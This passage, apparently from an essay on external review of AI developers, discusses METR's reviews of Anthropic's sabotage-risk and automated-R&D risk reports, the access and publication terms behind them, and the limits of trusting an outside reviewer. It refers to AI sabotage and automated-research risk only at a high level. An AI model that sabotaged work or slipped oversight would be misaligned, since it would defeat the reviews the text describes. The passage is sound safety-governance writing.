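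METR has had better access at other times. Anthropic provided an unredacted report and other materials for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, and extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. In the second review, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A laboratory and its reviewers can agree on the overall risk and still disagree about whether more precautions are needed yet.

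Anthropic's control over publication also varied. It could have vetoed or redacted the October review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after receiving its comments. For the November review, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so. Without such terms, readers might see the favorable reviews and never learn about the others.

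For most readers, outside review replaces trust in the developer with trust in METR. That is an improvement if METR has less to gain from a model's release, but readers still don't learn to assess the evidence. Anthropic's researchers could learn more by writing down their estimates and reasons before they read METR's. They could then discover that METR had reached the same conclusion for a different reason, though they still wouldn't know the true risk. If METR is right that the July models were low-risk mainly because of their limited abilities, the estimate will become less reliable as the models improve, even if Anthropic's safeguards don't get worse.
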